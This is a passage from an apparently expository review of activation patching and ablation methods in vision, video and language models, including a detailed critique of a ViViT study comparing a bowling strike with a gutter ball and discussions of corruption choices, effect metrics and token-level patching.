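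With random noise, the experimenter doesn't need to find a matching input. Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise leads to the same conclusions as replacing words. They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and compared it with swapping key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

In GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Adding noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, consistent with the earlier finding by Meng and colleagues. When they replaced words instead, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of patched layers, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did. In another model, however, word replacement gave the sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks.

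Experiments on the sentences about Mary and John suggest why the results differ. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, the average weights were 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of an earlier group of heads that guide the copying. This fully recovered the logit of the correct name after word replacement but recovered much less of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend word replacement wherever a suitable match exists.

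Golovanevsky and colleagues made a similar comparison in BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about still images. They used pairs of images that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. Patching MLP layers with these pairs identified the early and middle layers as important, whereas patching with noise identified only the last layer. In BLIP, pairs made with an image generator gave much the same result as natural pairs, which makes the result from pairs more believable. The comparison shows that the result depends on the corruption, but it can't establish which result is right, because nobody knows independently which layers matter.

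They did not require identical backgrounds, arguing that image encoders recognise objects in varied surroundings. The final answer may not depend on the background, but a patched state can still carry information about it. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, adding it to all visual tokens until accuracy drops to chance. This destroys information about the whole picture, so the experiment finds components that carry any kind of visual information.

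### Editing one part of an image

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited images to change one property and leave the rest alone. They had GPT-4o rewrite yes-or-no questions such as "Is the sofa red?" with a different property. A segmentation tool outlined the relevant region of the image, and an editing tool changed it to fit the new question. They checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10 per cent, which had failed or altered something else. They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and gave a different answer on the edited one.

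One study compared original and altered images using overall features from LLaVA's image encoder. For questions about colour, the cosine similarity was 0.92 after a local edit, 0.69 after an image generator redrew the whole picture and 0.60 after masking. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 0.88 at the lowest setting to 0.34 at the highest. A high score means that these overall features changed little, but properties other than the intended one may still have changed. For questions about actions, the similarity after local edits was 0.85. Actions may be harder to edit without changing anything else, which would matter even more for video.

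Wang and colleagues then applied patching to LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, using a dataset of 12,647 questions about attributes, objects and relations. They restored the outputs of attention or MLP layers at the question tokens and measured the logit of the correct answer. Restoring either type of output had an effect at the words for the queried property, mostly in layers 6 to 12. At the last token, the strongest attention effect was at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP. The strongest MLP effect was later, at layers 18 and 23 respectively.

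When they translated the layer outputs into vocabulary words, the important attention layers favoured clues such as "woman" and "ski", while the MLP layers favoured "yes" or "no". They conclude that attention retrieves relevant evidence and that the MLP layers have more influence on the final decision. The patching results alone support this only weakly, because denoising favours late components. The logit of the correct answer also rises if a patch makes both "yes" and "no" more likely.

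They studied single heads with a different replacement, the average output of the other heads in the same layer. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7 to 82.3 per cent. Removing the ten most harmful ones raised it to 88.5, and removing ten random heads left it almost unchanged at 84.6.

### Measuring the effect

The same patch can look decisive or negligible depending on how one measures the output. Suppose a model chooses only between "push left" and "push right". If $d$ is the logit of "push left" minus the logit of "push right", the probability of "push left" is

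$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Let $d$ be 8 on the clean clip and −8 on the corrupted one. The table gives the restoration score for several possible patches, first using the logit difference and then using the probability.

| $d$ after the patch | Probability of "push left" | Score from logit difference | Score from probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (corrupted) | 0.03% | 0 | 0 | Push right |
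| −4 | 1.8% | 0.25 | 0.02 | Push right |
| −1 | 26.9% | 0.44 | 0.27 | Push right |
| +1 | 73.1% | 0.56 | 0.73 | Push left |
| +4 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.98 | Push left |
| +8 (clean) | 99.97% | 1 | 1 | Push left |

Going from −8 to −4 closes a quarter of the logit gap but raises the probability by less than two percentage points. Going from +4 to +8 also adds less than two points, because the probability is already close to 100 per cent. A component responsible for either change would look unimportant if measured by probability. Near zero, a shift of 2 logits, from −1 to +1, raises the probability by 46 points. Heimersheim and Nanda regard logits as the more natural unit for comparing components, because components add their outputs to the residual stream.

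Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. It missed one such head in Zhang and Nanda's experiments because the corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed the head.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch simply damages the model. Suppose the logits for "push left" and "push right" are 10 and 6 on the clean clip and 6 and 10 on the corrupted one. If a patch disrupts the model and both logits fall to 2, the difference rises from −4 to 0 and the score is 0.5, even though the logit for the clean answer has fallen from 6 to 2. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the damage.

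Accuracy measures only whether the answer changes. In the table, patches that reach +1 and +8 score the same, and a patch that reaches −1 scores zero. Accuracy therefore works poorly when many components each contribute a little, but it shows clearly whether a larger set of components controls the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies images that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry, reports both a logit-based score and the share of answers that flip.

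Video-language models often answer in several words, and two answers may begin with the same one. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) handles this by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, q, a_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. The difference between the sums for the clean and corrupted answers replaces the logit difference in the restoration score.

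Some experiments have no answers to compare, because the model is an encoder or because it gives both clips the same label, as in Chereddy's bowling pair. One can then measure how close a later internal state comes to its clean value:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert s_{\text{corrupted}} - s_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

Scoring a patch by the fraction of the distance to the clean state that it removes treats every direction in the state as equally important, though the rest of the model may not. For example, a state of two numbers might be (0, 0) in the clean run and (3, 4) in the corrupted run, with a classifier that uses only the first number. A patch that produces (3, 0) scores 0.4 but has no effect on the output, while one that produces (0, 4) scores only 0.2 but restores the output completely. If a probe can read the feature under study from the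 state, measuring the change along the probe's direction is more specific, although the model may not use that direction either.

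## A bowling strike and a gutter ball in ViViT, analysed from end to end

Chereddy used attention maps, a probe, ablation and activation patching on one pair of bowling clips to test whether a classifier trained only to name actions also represents how an action turns out. In one clip the ball knocks down the pins, and in the other it rolls into the gutter, but ViViT-B labels both "bowling". Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence about the outcome and that MLP layers compose it into a concept of success. The experiments support only the narrower claim that replacing attention or MLP outputs can shift the model's final state.

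### Two clips with one label

Each clip lasts ten seconds, but ViViT-B takes only 32 frames, and Chereddy's code picks the starting point at random. A fixed random seed of 42 makes the choice repeatable, but it does not align the two throws in time, and another seed could select a different stage of the action. The example code in Hugging Face's *Video Vision Transformer (ViViT)*, the documentation for the version of the model that Chereddy used, takes 32 neighbouring frames from a ten-second clip, which is about one second of video. With so short a window, the seed can determine whether the input includes the pins. Chereddy's attention maps show the ball hitting the pins, so seed 42 captured the strike.

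The two clips have the same label but different logits. The logit for "bowling" exceeds the logit for "throwing ball" by 7.96 for the strike and by 10.14 for the gutter ball. Chereddy describes the outcome information as effectively invisible to anyone who monitors only the outputs. Someone who recorded the logits would notice a difference between these clips, but could not tell whether the outcome or the scenery caused it.

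To find where the model represents the outcome, Chereddy subtracted the gutter clip's internal states from the strike's and measured the length (L2 norm) of the difference. The average length rises from about 75 at block 5 to over 250 at block 11, the last of the 12 blocks (numbered from 0). Chereddy reports an increase of over 300 per cent, but a rise from 75 to 250 is 233 per cent. Because the growth comes late, Chereddy argues that the model is computing something abstract and not just registering background texture.

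The difference may grow simply because the states themselves get longer with depth, since every block adds to the residual stream. If their length went from 300 to 1,000 over the same blocks, the difference would be 25 per cent of the state's length at both the start and the end, and the blocks would not have amplified it relative to the states. Dividing the difference by the length of the states would settle this.

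Length also does not measure direction. If block 5's difference of 75 stayed unchanged and later blocks added an unrelated difference of 239 at right angles to it, the total would be about 250. An amplified signal would keep roughly the same direction from block to block. Chereddy could have checked this with the cosine between the differences at successive blocks.

Chereddy attributes the probe's perfect accuracy to superficial differences between the clips. Geometry alone makes such a score easy to get. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any two distinct points, and it can fit any labelling of up to 769 points if they are affinely independent. The length of the difference vector comes from the same two clips, so it also reflects every superficial difference between them. Its late growth cannot show that those differences have disappeared.

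### Removing 313 tokens

Chereddy next tested whether the label "bowling" depends on the ball and the pins. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the contributions of separate parts of the model, which is possible because the final classifier is linear. Chereddy used it to rank the tokens by their contribution to the "bowling" logit, then set the top 10 per cent, 313 tokens, to zero. In the strike, most of the high-ranking tokens cover the rolling ball and its impact on the pins.

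The "bowling" logit fell from 16.995 to 16.658 for the strike and from 16.520 to 16.504 for the gutter ball. The "throwing ball" logit rose slightly in both. For the strike, the model still strongly favoured "bowling", giving it about 1,850 times the probability of "throwing ball". In another write-up of the study, Chereddy zeroed a hand-chosen region around the ball and pins, and the "bowling" logit rose from 16.688 to 16.826.

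Chereddy infers from this resilience that the outcome circuit operates independently of the classification. The experiment cannot show that, because it measured only the class logits and not how removing the 313 tokens affected the difference between strike and gutter ball. To show independence, one would have to remove the outcome information and find the label unchanged, and also disrupt the label and find the outcome information intact.

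Redundancy would explain the result just as well. The other 2,800 or so tokens still show most of the scene, which may be enough to recognise bowling. ViViT can do without much of its input in other settings too. In *Video How Do Your Tokens Merge* (2025), merging tokens without retraining made video transformers about 2.5 times as fast and lowered ViViT's accuracy by an average of 0.55 per cent. Merging keeps some of the information that zeroing deletes, so the comparison is loose. Zeroing 313 random tokens would have given a better baseline.

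The depth at which Chereddy zeroed the tokens also matters, but the paper does not specify it. After a few blocks, attention may already have copied information about the ball to other positions, where it would survive the ablation.

### Patching attention and MLP outputs

In the main experiment, Chereddy reran the gutter clip, replacing one component's output with its output from the strike run. Each patch replaced either a block's attention output, with all 12 heads together, or its MLP output. Because there was no pair of answers to compare, Chereddy measured how much of the difference at block 11 each patch recovered.

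| Block | Attention (%) | MLP (%) | MLP minus attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4 | 60.2 | +5.8 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 57.5 | +7.3 |
| 6 | 43.6 | 49.1 | +5.5 |
| 7 | 40.4 | 42.6 | +2.2 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 42.1 | +4.4 |
| 9 | 44.4 | 58.7 | +14.2 |
| 10 | 47.6 | 43.4 | −4.2 |

Chereddy interprets these numbers as showing that attention contributes partially while the MLP layers drive the result. The difference is small. Attention averages 45 per cent and the MLP layers 51, the two ranges overlap, and attention scores higher at block 10. None of the 14 scores lies at least two standard deviations from the mean, the threshold Zhang and Nanda used to detect important attention heads in a language model.

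Denoising is biased towards late components, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, and this also favours the MLP layers. In each ViViT block, the MLP output from the strike run already reflects that block's attention output, whereas the patched attention output includes nothing from the MLP layer that follows. The MLP layers could therefore score higher than the attention layers even if they contributed no more to the outcome.

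Chereddy tested only blocks 4 to 10. The MLP layer of block 4 scored highest, and block 4 is the earliest block tested, one before the reported amplification starts. A change at block 4 can affect seven later blocks, so early patches may score highly regardless of what information they carry. Results for blocks 0 to 3 would help show whether something specific to the outcome begins around block 4.

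The percentages also differ between the two write-ups. In the other write-up, Chereddy reports 45 to 65 per cent for attention and over 100 per cent for the MLP layers, and concludes that any single MLP layer from block 4 onwards can create the whole success signal. In the paper, no MLP layer recovers more than about 60 per cent, yet a figure caption still calls the MLP layers causally sufficient. The starting logit for the strike is 16.688 in one version and 16.995 in the other, so the inputs or their processing must have changed. It is unclear whether this explains the lower MLP scores.

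This experiment is easy to get wrong because of a detail in Hugging Face's *PyTorch ViViT model* (2023), the code that runs the network. The module at the end of each MLP layer adds the residual stream to the layer's own output, so saving and patching the module's output replaces the entire residual state. Patching it at every position would restore the strike's final state exactly and score 100 per cent, so an every-position patch cannot explain the paper's lower figures. A patch at the classification token alone could produce almost any score. A report of an MLP patch in this model therefore needs to specify both the module and the positions.

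### What the recovery score measures

Let $\Delta$ be the strike's state minus the gutter clip's state at block 11, and let $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ be the change that a patch makes to the gutter clip's state there. Chereddy computes

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta) \cdot 100\%.$$

The fraction compares the lengths of the two changes. The formula uses only the sign of the dot product, which is positive if the patch moves the state even slightly towards the strike and negative if it moves the state even slightly away. The formula therefore measures how far the state moved but captures little about the direction.

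To find how much of the movement lies along the target direction, one can multiply the length ratio $r$ by the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two changes:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2} = r c.$$

The remaining distance to the strike's state, as a fraction of the original distance, is $\sqrt{1 - 2rc + r^2}$. The table shows what a 60 per cent recovery could mean for different angles.

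| Cosine | Chereddy's recovery | Movement along the target direction | Distance to the strike's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 60% shorter |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 13% shorter |
| 0.3 | 60% | 18% | Unchanged |
| 0.1 | 60% | 6% | 11% longer |
| −0.1 | −60% | −6% | 22% longer |

With a cosine of 0.1, the patch scores 60 per cent but restores only 6 per cent of the target difference, and it leaves the state further from the strike than before. A small change in angle across 90 degrees turns −60 per cent into +60 per cent. Chereddy reports no cosines, so readers cannot tell from the published scores which row of the table applies.

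All 14 scores are positive, but this doesn't show that the patches carry a common outcome signal. The difference between two final states is the sum of the differences in what each component added, plus the difference between the input tokens. On balance, those terms must point towards the total, whatever the clips show. Patches between two strikes filmed in different alleys would probably also score positive.

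The scores add up to about 672 per cent, even without the five untested blocks, so they are not shares of one signal. This may be partly because a patch in an early block changes what later components compute, so the same effect can be counted several times. The scores are also ratios of lengths, and the lengths of separate changes don't generally add up to the length of the total change. If four components contributed equal changes at right angles to one another, each would supply a quarter of the total but have half its length, and the four scores would sum to 200 per cent. Chereddy takes the fact that no component scored 100 per cent as confirmation that the model builds the outcome cumulatively across a distributed circuit. Separate length ratios cannot test that claim, but patching several components together would.

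The paper doesn't specify which tokens the difference at block 11 covers. If it covers all 3,137 tokens, nearly all of the measurement concerns final states that the classifier never uses.

### What one pair leaves open

The two recordings differ in more than the outcome. Chereddy patched whole outputs rather than individual tokens, so we cannot tell from the results whether the pins or the back wall produced the effect. Chereddy also did not run a control that patched between two different strikes. If those patches moved the final state just as far, the recovery scores would have little to do with success.

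Chereddy acknowledges part of this in the paper, naming the single pair and single model as the main limitation, accepting that background textures might explain the circuit, and describing the results as not yet generalisable. In the other write-up, Chereddy adds that error bars do not apply because the experiment is deterministic. A fixed seed makes each run repeatable, but repeating the analysis with 20 different seeds would show how much the scores vary with the choice of frames. Zhang and Nanda averaged their results for one language task over 500 prompts.

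Chereddy also considers this kind of analysis too laborious to do by hand at scale. But the 14 patches need only 16 runs per pair, including the two unpatched runs, so a hundred pairs would take 1,600 runs, a modest amount of computation for a model of this size.

Despite these limits, Chereddy maintains that the study proves that "hidden cognition", an internal representation richer than the model's output, exists. One good example would be enough to prove this, but it would have to show that the model represents the outcome, and so far the study has shown only that two different videos produce different states. The weaker causal claim holds for this pair. If the patches were carried out as described, changing a single attention or MLP output in blocks 4 to 10 shifts the final state considerably.

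The first half of "attention gathers, MLPs compose" is true of any transformer, because only attention can bring an MLP layer information from other tokens. The claim is informative if attention delivers separate pieces of evidence, such as the ball's path and the state of the pins, and an MLP layer combines them into an outcome that was not available before. The recovery scores do not test whether this happens.

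### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use several hundred strikes and gutter balls from many bowling alleys, pairing each strike with a gutter ball from the same lane, bowler and camera. A simulator could produce even better pairs by repeating a throw and changing only the last part of the ball's path.

The next step is to obtain an output that depends on the outcome. One can train a linear classifier on ViViT's final classification token to separate strikes from gutter balls, then test it on alleys that were not in the training set. If the classifier fails there, the token has no simple outcome signal to trace. If it works, the logit difference between "strike" and "gutter ball" can replace the length ratio, and the ordinary restoration score can be computed. Huang and Chang had a suitable output because they had trained their image transformer to count. Here, ViViT should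 stay frozen, because further training on outcomes could create the representation that the experiment is supposed to find.

The experiment would then patch states in both directions between strikes and gutter balls, with pairs of strikes as a control. A patch between two strikes may change the final state a lot, but it should hardly change the outcome score. Taking the strike's states from a video of a different alley would test whether the effect holds when the setting changes. Patching the ball and pins separately from the background would show which part of the picture supplies the information, at least in early blocks, before attention has mixed the tokens.

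To test the division of labour, one could patch a block's attention output twice, first letting the MLP layers in that block and all later blocks compute as usual, then holding them at their outputs from the gutter run. If the first patch restored much of the outcome score and the second almost none, the attention output would affect the outcome mainly by changing what the MLP layers compute, as Chereddy's account predicts. If both patches restored about the same amount, the attention output would already carry the outcome in a form the classifier can use, and the MLP layers would not be needed to compose it.

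Even a clear result would apply only to bowling. Chereddy suggests repeating the analysis with successful and missed golf swings. Other researchers have tested outcome recognition in four other video encoders. If the same components in ViViT affected the outcome score for both sports, and a classifier trained on bowling could also tell a hit from a miss in golf, it would be reasonable to say that ViViT has a concept of success.

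## Finding which tokens carry the information

To find which part of a clip the model's answer depends on, such as the pins or the back wall in Chereddy's videos, an experimenter patches the residual stream at chosen token positions and repeats this at different layers.

The most thorough version is a sweep, which patches every position after every block, one at a time, and arranges the restoration scores in a grid. For one pair of clips in ViViT-B, this takes 37,644 patched runs. A patch doesn't change the blocks before it, so an experimenter who has saved the corrupted run can start each patched run there and compute an average of only 5.5 of the 12 blocks. A hundred pairs would still need almost 3.8 million runs.

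### Patching tokens in groups

A sweep needs far fewer runs if several tokens are patched at once. ViViT-B has 16 time slices and 12 layers, so patching one whole slice at a time at each layer takes 192 runs. The classification token belongs to no slice, so patching it at each layer takes another 12.

| What one patch covers | Patches per block | Runs for 12 blocks | What the score cannot separate |
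|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 3,137 | 37,644 | Nothing smaller than a tubelet |
| One place at all times (16 tokens) | 196 | 2,352 | Different moments |
| One time slice (196 tokens) | 16 | 192 | Different objects in the scene |
| One object throughout the clip | 1 | 12 | Parts of the object, and moments |

Patching groups of tokens can also reveal effects that patching single tokens misses. Suppose 30 tokens cover a box, and the model needs clean states in any ten of them to recognise which way the box moves. Restoring one token has no effect, but restoring all 30 brings back the correct answer. Corrupting just one token, as in noising, also has no effect, because the other 29 still carry the information.

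A group score doesn't show which tokens in the group produced the effect. If a time slice scores 0.8, the effect might come from one token on the hand or from all 196 together. Large groups also tend to score higher because they replace more of the state, so an object's score needs to be compared with the scores of other groups of the same size.

Grouping tokens by object is harder in video than in a still image because the object moves. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) uses synthetic clips of a moving ball and, for each frame, selects the token whose image patch contains the ball's centre. The study uses these tokens to follow a feature over time, but an experimenter could also use them to choose which positions to patch. If the ball takes different paths in the two clips, the group has to include the tokens along both paths.

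### How the readout shapes the map

A map of restoration scores also depends on which final tokens the model uses for its answer. ViViT's classifier uses only the classification token, so in every sweep the effect will move to that token by the last block, regardless of the clip. Only the depth at which this happens and the positions that matter before it are evidence of what the model has learned.

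An encoder whose probe averages all its tokens produces a very different map. Let $s_i$ be the final token at position $i$, and let $w$ be the difference between a linear classifier's weights for the two answers. The logit difference is $w^\top$ times the average token, plus a constant, so patching token $i$ alone gives

$$\text{restoration score}_i = \frac{w^\top (s_i^{\text{clean}} - s_i^{\text{corrupted}})}{\sum_j w^\top (s_j^{\text{clean}} - s_j^{\text{corrupted}})}.$$

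Here the scores of all the final tokens do add up to 1. V-JEPA has 1,568 tokens, so the mean score is 1/1,568 (about 0.0006), and a single-token map would look almost blank even if every final token contained complete information about the direction of a push. Patching one of the encoder's eight time slices at a time would give a mean score of 1/8.

The 1/1,568 limit applies only to patches on the final tokens. A patch in an early block can change many tokens in later blocks through attention, so one early token can score far above the limit. With an attentive probe, a patch to a final token changes both its value and the weight the probe gives it, and a few tokens may dominate the map. Two encoders could therefore store the same information in the same places and still produce different maps because their probes differ.

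### Information that a probe can find but the model does not use

Huang and Chang's counting transformer also takes its answer from the classification token. Patching had shown that a shape's token in the middle layers can change the count. Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from either the classification token or one randomly chosen shape token per image, and compared where the probes succeeded with where patching changed the count.

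| State | Can the probe predict the count? | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape token, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape token, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Classification token, middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Classification token, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

For shape tokens, the readout explains the lack of an effect only after the last block. A patch one or two blocks earlier could still change the answer through attention, so the lack of an effect there is a finding about the model. In one example with four shapes, restoring a shape's token raised the count in the middle layers but had no effect in the last three.

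The classification token's result in the middle layers is harder to interpret. After the patch, that token holds the clean count, but the image tokens are still corrupted. Later blocks keep adding information from those tokens, which may overwrite the patched count. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation, which they call preliminary. Patching the classification token and the shape tokens together would test this explanation.

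The low probe accuracy for shape tokens in the middle layers could also be due to too little training data, since the probe takes 768 numbers as input and the training split had only 750 images. But the same amount of data was enough for the classification token, so the difference between the two is probably real.

Patching the tokens of several shapes together sometimes restored the full count. When the clean image had three shapes and the corrupted one lacked the rectangle, restoring the tokens of the two remaining squares raised the count from 2 to 3. But when the corrupted image kept only one of four shapes, restoring the tokens of that shape and any two others never returned the count to 4.

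### Do the object's own tokens carry the answer?

When a model answers a question about an object in a video, it may draw on the object itself or on the scene around it. In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in several video-language models with questions such as "Which object did the person throw in the video?" They supplied the start of the answer, "The object is", and checked the model's next word. They also asked whether the object was in the video, with "yes" as the correct answer.

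The intervention removes information by replacing each chosen video token with the same average vector as the tokens enter the language model. This vector is the average of the visual tokens from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The object group consists of tokens whose image patches lie entirely inside the object's bounding box. The table gives the results for LLaVA-NeXT-V, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on video.

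| Tokens replaced | Average number | Open questions (%) | Yes-or-no questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Unusually large vectors | 13 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Random | 900 | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| Object | 354 | 17.3 | 62.3 |
| Object and two tokens around it | 634 | 7.4 | 44.9 |

Replacing 354 object tokens did far more damage than replacing 900 random ones, but part of this effect comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose their examples. They kept an example only if the model answered correctly on the original video and failed when they masked the critical object. Replacing the object's tokens is much like masking its pixels, so a large drop was almost certain unless the vision encoder had already copied the information to other tokens. The experiment does show that, in most of these examples, the encoder had not copied enough information to the remaining tokens for the model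 to still answer correctly.

The random control is also too easy. Removing scattered tokens leaves most of every object visible, but removing the object tokens takes out a solid region. A fairer control would remove a region of the same size and shape that covers something else. The yes-or-no results suggest that the surroundings also matter, because the model still answered "yes" 62 per cent of the time without the object's tokens. It may have inferred the object from the scene, or it may tend to answer "yes" regardless.

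Zhang and colleagues next filled the object's positions with the embedding of its written name, for example "towel". Accuracy on open questions rose from 17.3 to 82.9 per cent, and a wrong name made the answers worse. They conclude that effective reasoning relies on concepts in a form close to language. A simpler explanation is that the model could be copying the inserted word, which is also the answer to the question. Inserting the name and asking about something else, such as what the person did with the object, would test whether the model does more than copy.

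They describe results from the versions with 34 billion parameters as closely similar, but some of the controls behave very differently there. In the image-trained version, replacing 100 random tokens lowered accuracy on open questions to 54.3 per cent. In the video-trained version, replacing the 13 unusually large vectors lowered yes-or-no accuracy to 1.8 per cent, while replacing 304 object tokens lowered it to 11.7 per cent. A map based only on the object's position would not show whatever those 13 tokens do in the larger model.

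A follow-up experiment that blocked attention seemed to give the opposite result. In LLaVA-NeXT-V, blocking the final token's attention to the object tokens in every layer lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while blocking its attention to all the other video tokens lowered it by 97. The comparison is uneven because there are far more of the other tokens. Information about the object can also still reach the final token through the question tokens, because the experiment did not block that route.

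### Important tokens outside the object

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted pictures with noise, then restored single clean tokens in the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They measured how much of the original score each token recovered. Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object in the caption was only 0.062. In six larger models and with two kinds of corruption, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

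The measure of overlap is misleading, so these numbers are not good evidence that the important tokens are mostly outside the object. The measure divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area that the two cover, so a small patch scores low even when it lies entirely inside a large box. One token given as an example of a mismatch recovered 72 per cent of the score but had an overlap of 0.049, about what a patch entirely inside a box of 20 patches would get.

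If the correlation pools pictures with boxes of different sizes, tokens on large objects will appear poorly matched. Several other influential tokens did not overlap the box, so part of the mismatch is real. Recording whether each patch lies inside or outside the box would give a clearer answer. The corruption also matters, because when noise covers the whole picture, restoring a token can help by bringing back the background.

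Restoring a few tokens can be enough to correct a model's answer, whether or not they lie on the object. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs and selected cases where this turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then restored clean tokens in order of importance, as estimated from gradients. In the vision encoders of four models, restoring 12 to 23 tokens corrected half as many answers as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order took 4 to 15 times as many to reach the same result.

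The tokens that changed most were not always the useful ones. In LLaVA-1.5, reaching the halfway mark took about 15 tokens when ranked by the gradient-based estimate, 127 in random order and 199 when ranked by how much the damage had changed them, so choosing the tokens that changed most was worse than choosing at random.

### When the information leaves the image tokens

Restoring image tokens works only up to a certain depth in the language model. Bhutani and colleagues restored all the image tokens in seven models, one layer at a time. This corrected 92 to 100 per cent of the answers in early layers and at most 2 per cent in the last layers tested. The effect fell below half after about 10 of 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5, 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. In the five models they probed, the image tokens still contained readable information at layers where restoring them no longer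 worked, much as in the counting transformer.

Restoring the text tokens that follow the image gave the reverse pattern, because by the later layers those tokens had taken in the relevant information from the image. The two curves overlap for between 1.3 and 4.4 layers, where restoring either group is enough because, as in the OR network, there are two copies of the information. Putting clean text states into the degraded run produces the same mixture of states as putting degraded image states into the clean run, so reporting the two results as independent evidence would count one experiment twice.

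In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift from image tokens to text tokens, using mirrored photographs and questions about left and right. Patching image tokens changed the answer in early layers, and patching all the text tokens changed it in later ones. Patching only the words that name the objects changed it in a narrow band of layers in between. This suggests that the model attaches an object's location to its name in the question before working out the answer.

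To test this more directly, they placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the hidden state at the object's name in the question. They subtracted the average over all cells, then averaged over many objects to get a vector for each location. Adding the vector for one side and subtracting the vector for the other reversed the answer in a median of about 64 per cent of cases across 11 models. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5 per cent. The location vectors clearly have an effect, but the high rate for random vectors means many of the reversals may come from disturbing the hidden state alone.

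Visual information does not pass through the question tokens for every question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* distinguishes a direct route, in which visual information moves from the image tokens straight to the last token, from a text-mediated route, in which it passes through the question tokens first. The study gave Qwen3-VL-4B a picture and a question, then replaced the states of the question tokens in all layers with states from a run on a different picture. If the answer matched the second picture, the model was relying on the question tokens.

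When the question was about how two objects are arranged, the answer followed the question tokens in 98 per cent of synthetic images and 91 per cent of photographs. For naming an object, the figures were 0 and 3 per cent. For locating a single object, they were 0 and 90 per cent, so the route the information took in this task depended on the type of image. When the prompt for naming an object listed the possible answers, more of the information passed through the question tokens. Bhutani and colleagues listed possible answers in all their questions, which may be one reason image tokens lost their effect so consistently in their experiments.

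The same study shows why removing information can give different results from patching. When the last token could not attend to the image in any layer, the model named objects almost as well as before, even though patching had shown that it normally uses this route. When the researchers fed the model random noise and inserted question-token states from a run on the real photograph, it named the right object in 82 per cent of cases. The question tokens contain enough information to name the object, but the model relies on them mainly when the image tokens contain nothing useful.

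### Extending this to video

Kim and colleagues blocked attention in video-language models and found that information passes from the video tokens to the question tokens and then to the last token. Kang and colleagues report a signal for time in such models that resembles their location vectors. Patching of video tokens has been coarser so far. Rahman restored the states of all video tokens in shuffled clips. Patching only the second half of the language model's layers still recovered 64 to 83 per cent of the lost accuracy in four models, but only 13 per cent in a fifth, Molmo2-O-7B. Most of these models therefore still use the video tokens late in the network, but the patches do not show which frames or objects they use.

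Some information about time may not be in the video tokens. In ViViT, a residual patch copies the position vector along with everything else. The models in Rahman's study instead rotate queries and keys in every attention step by an amount that depends on position, and patching the residual stream doesn't change these rotations.

Rahman gave Qwen3-VL intact frames with reversed position numbers. Accuracy fell from 70.3 to 65.5 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter version and from 73.7 to 67.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter version. Restoring the clean states of all video tokens before the fourth layer barely changed accuracy, which was then 65.5 and 68.0 per cent. The later layers still used the reversed positions, and a probe suggests that these layers compute the order of frames. In the smaller model, with normal positions, the probe identified a frame's place in the sequence with 27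 per cent accuracy before the fourth layer and 84 per cent by layer 20. A sweep that patches only token states could therefore miss a cause of errors about order.

None of these experiments patched a single video token, a time slice or a moving object from one clip into a matched clip. We therefore don't know whether information about a push stays with the box as it moves, collects in the tokens at the moment of contact or spreads through the whole clip. Patching between matched clips of a hand pushing a box left and right would test this directly. In ViViT-B, separately patching the box, the hand and an equally large piece of background after each block would take 36 runs per pair in each patching direction. Finding which time slices matter would take another 192.

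## Finding which attention heads and MLP layers matter, singly and in groups

If patching the tokens of a moving box changes the model's answer, those tokens carry the relevant information, but many attention heads and MLP layers could have added that information. Experimenters can narrow down the candidates through ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what the model can no longer do.

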